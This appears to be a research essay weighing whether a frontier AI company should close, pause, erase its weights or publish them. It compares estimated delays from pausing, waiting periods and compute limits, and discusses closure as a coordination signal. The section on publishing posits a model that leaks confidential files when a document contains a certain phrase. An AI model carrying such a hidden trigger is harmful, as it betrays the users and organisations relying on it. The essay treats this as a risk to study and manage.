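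A developer that wants its weights erased should therefore close while it can still pay its debts. It could then settle with its creditors and, if its shareholders agreed, delete the weights without asking a bankruptcy judge to approve the loss of a valuable asset. If it waited until the money ran out, the decision would pass to people whose job is to sell the company's remaining assets.

### How much time one company's absence buys

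In a small example of one company holding back, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him explaining that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that customers kept their existing models and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety-related projects.

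The AI Futures Project estimated a much shorter delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days' delay to dangerous capabilities, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low because it assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes an earlier version of the group's forecasting model. The model projects how the length of coding tasks that AI can complete will grow with computing power, human labour and AI's own help with research. It also tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Postponing one training run removes few of these inputs. Researchers can keep running experiments for six weeks and then start the run with better methods.

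Only some of the numbers in the forecasting model come from data, and its makers call the rest intuitive guesses. When they rebuilt it in 2025, their median forecast for the full automation of coding moved by about three to five years. The estimate of two to three days is more robust than that revision suggests, because it compares two forecasts from the same model and many errors affect both equally. It would still be badly wrong if research depended more on having the newest model than the forecasters assume. It could also be too high if Anthropic had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, as a commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

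Other measures would cause longer delays because they affect research for longer. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. It finds that even a long wait has a limited effect, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. In its example of a company without a limit, the share is 64%.

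| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone one pre-training run by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
| Wait 14 days, as above | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait 60–90 days | About 2 months to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
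| Wait 60 days | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Limit capability research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year to the point where AI rapidly improves itself | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates don't cover a company that closes permanently. Closing would end all of the company's research rather than postpone part of it, but rivals would take over some of its staff and chips. Suppose the leading company would build a dangerous model in 24 months and its closest rival in 27. If the leader closes and nothing else changes, the dangerous model arrives three months later. If the leader's former staff and chips let the rival work 10% faster, the rival needs about 24.5 months, and the delay shrinks to about two weeks. If the rival works 20% faster, the dangerous model arrives six weeks earlier than if the leader had stayed open.

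Closing the leading company could also slow its rivals. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and fewer advances to steal. If the rival in the example had relied on copying the leader and now works 10% slower, it needs 30 months, and the leader's closure gains six months. Closing a company that is not in the lead gains no time unless it somehow slows the leader.

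Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. If so, the few months of delay that one company's closure might bring would matter mainly if they gave others time to agree on a longer slowdown.

### Closing as a signal

People who want a company to close mostly argue that closing would send a message. One commenter on *A frontier AI company should shut down* thought that a company that sacrificed itself could create a Schelling point, an obvious choice that others can coordinate on without a prior agreement. Lifland makes a similar argument about pausing. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail.

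Leaders sometimes change their minds after a shock. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman described the Hugging Face attack as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that AI companies might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. The sudden end of a major competitor might have a similar effect, although it would not reveal a new danger as the attack did.

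If AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, one company's departure gives the others no reason to stop. All of them would be better off if they all slowed down, but each does best by racing whatever the others do. A departure can work as a signal only if some companies would sincerely prefer to slow down once they trusted their rivals to do so. Several have said that they would, but a company can say this without meaning it.

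A company that pauses may be more useful than one that has shut down. It can offer to stay paused if others join it and threaten to resume if they cheat. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports Anthropic's view that a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies publish how they use their computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each company deciding separately. A company that has shut down does not need to prove its own restraint, but the remaining companies would still have to trust each other.

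Rivals could also turn the message to their own advantage. A commenter on *A frontier AI company should shut down* imagined a competitor announcing, the day after a shutdown, that AI was now so powerful that one company had closed in fear. The competitor would then claim that its own new safety technique had solved the problem and urge investors to act quickly. Another commenter expected new companies to fill the gap in the market. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that refusing to build AI may leave it to authoritarian states, though he wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

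A commenter on StanislavKrym's post put this objection into numbers. Suppose that powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company builds it first, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If the careful company has a one-in-three chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 67%. If the company closes, that chance falls to 60% unless the signal works. Suppose also that a successful signal leads to an agreement that raises the chance to 90%. Closing is then better only if it has more than about a 22% chance of producing that agreement.

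Whether closing is the better choice depends mostly on how much safer the careful company is. If its chance of success is 65% instead of 80%, the signal sent by closing needs only about a 6% chance of working. People who think today's safety research does little to prevent an AI takeover should therefore find closing much more attractive than Amodei does. But they also need some reason to expect an agreement, which even *A frontier AI company should shut down* describes as unlikely.

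### Publishing the model and then dissolving

If a company erases its model's weights before dissolving, the model is gone, but if it publishes them, people go on using the model with no one responsible for it. Suppose researchers discover a year later that the model leaks confidential files when a document contains a certain phrase. A company that still existed could trace the fault in its training data, warn its users, release a corrected version and help investigators work out which attacks had used the model. After dissolution, outsiders would have to do all of this with whatever records the company had published.

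The law would offer limited help. Delaware keeps a dissolved corporation in existence for at least three years so that people can sue it and it can settle its debts, but it cannot carry on its business during that time. Someone harmed by the model later may have nobody to sue except the person who misused it. The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a very powerful general-purpose model to assess its risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open, but a provider that no longer exists cannot do either.

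Another organisation could take over some of these duties. In 2002 investors closed the company behind Blender, a program for making 3D animation. Blender's creator, Ton Roosendaal, set up a foundation, and users raised €100,000 to buy the rights to the source code, which the foundation then published. Volunteers and paid developers have improved Blender since. Before dissolving, an AI developer could prepare a similar foundation and give it money, test results and some experienced staff.

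Blender's foundation needed little more than the code and people who could program. A foundation for a leading AI model would need the training data and a great deal of computing power to correct serious faults. Even then, criminals could keep the faulty version. A foundation with enough data and computing power to correct faults well could also train a stronger model, so its leaders would need oversight, just as the old company's did.

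Publishing the model without dissolving the company avoids most of this problem, because the company can still maintain the model and answer for it in court. The exception is when the company's own leaders are misusing the model. Dissolution would then take away their staff, but they could still rent chips to run their own copy, without the auditors and colleagues who might have noticed the misuse.

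Shutting down the company and publishing its model weights also work against each other. Rivals could study and build on the company's best model, which could cancel the few months' delay that its departure might have gained. A company can also hardly persuade governments that its model is too dangerous to build while letting anyone download it for free.
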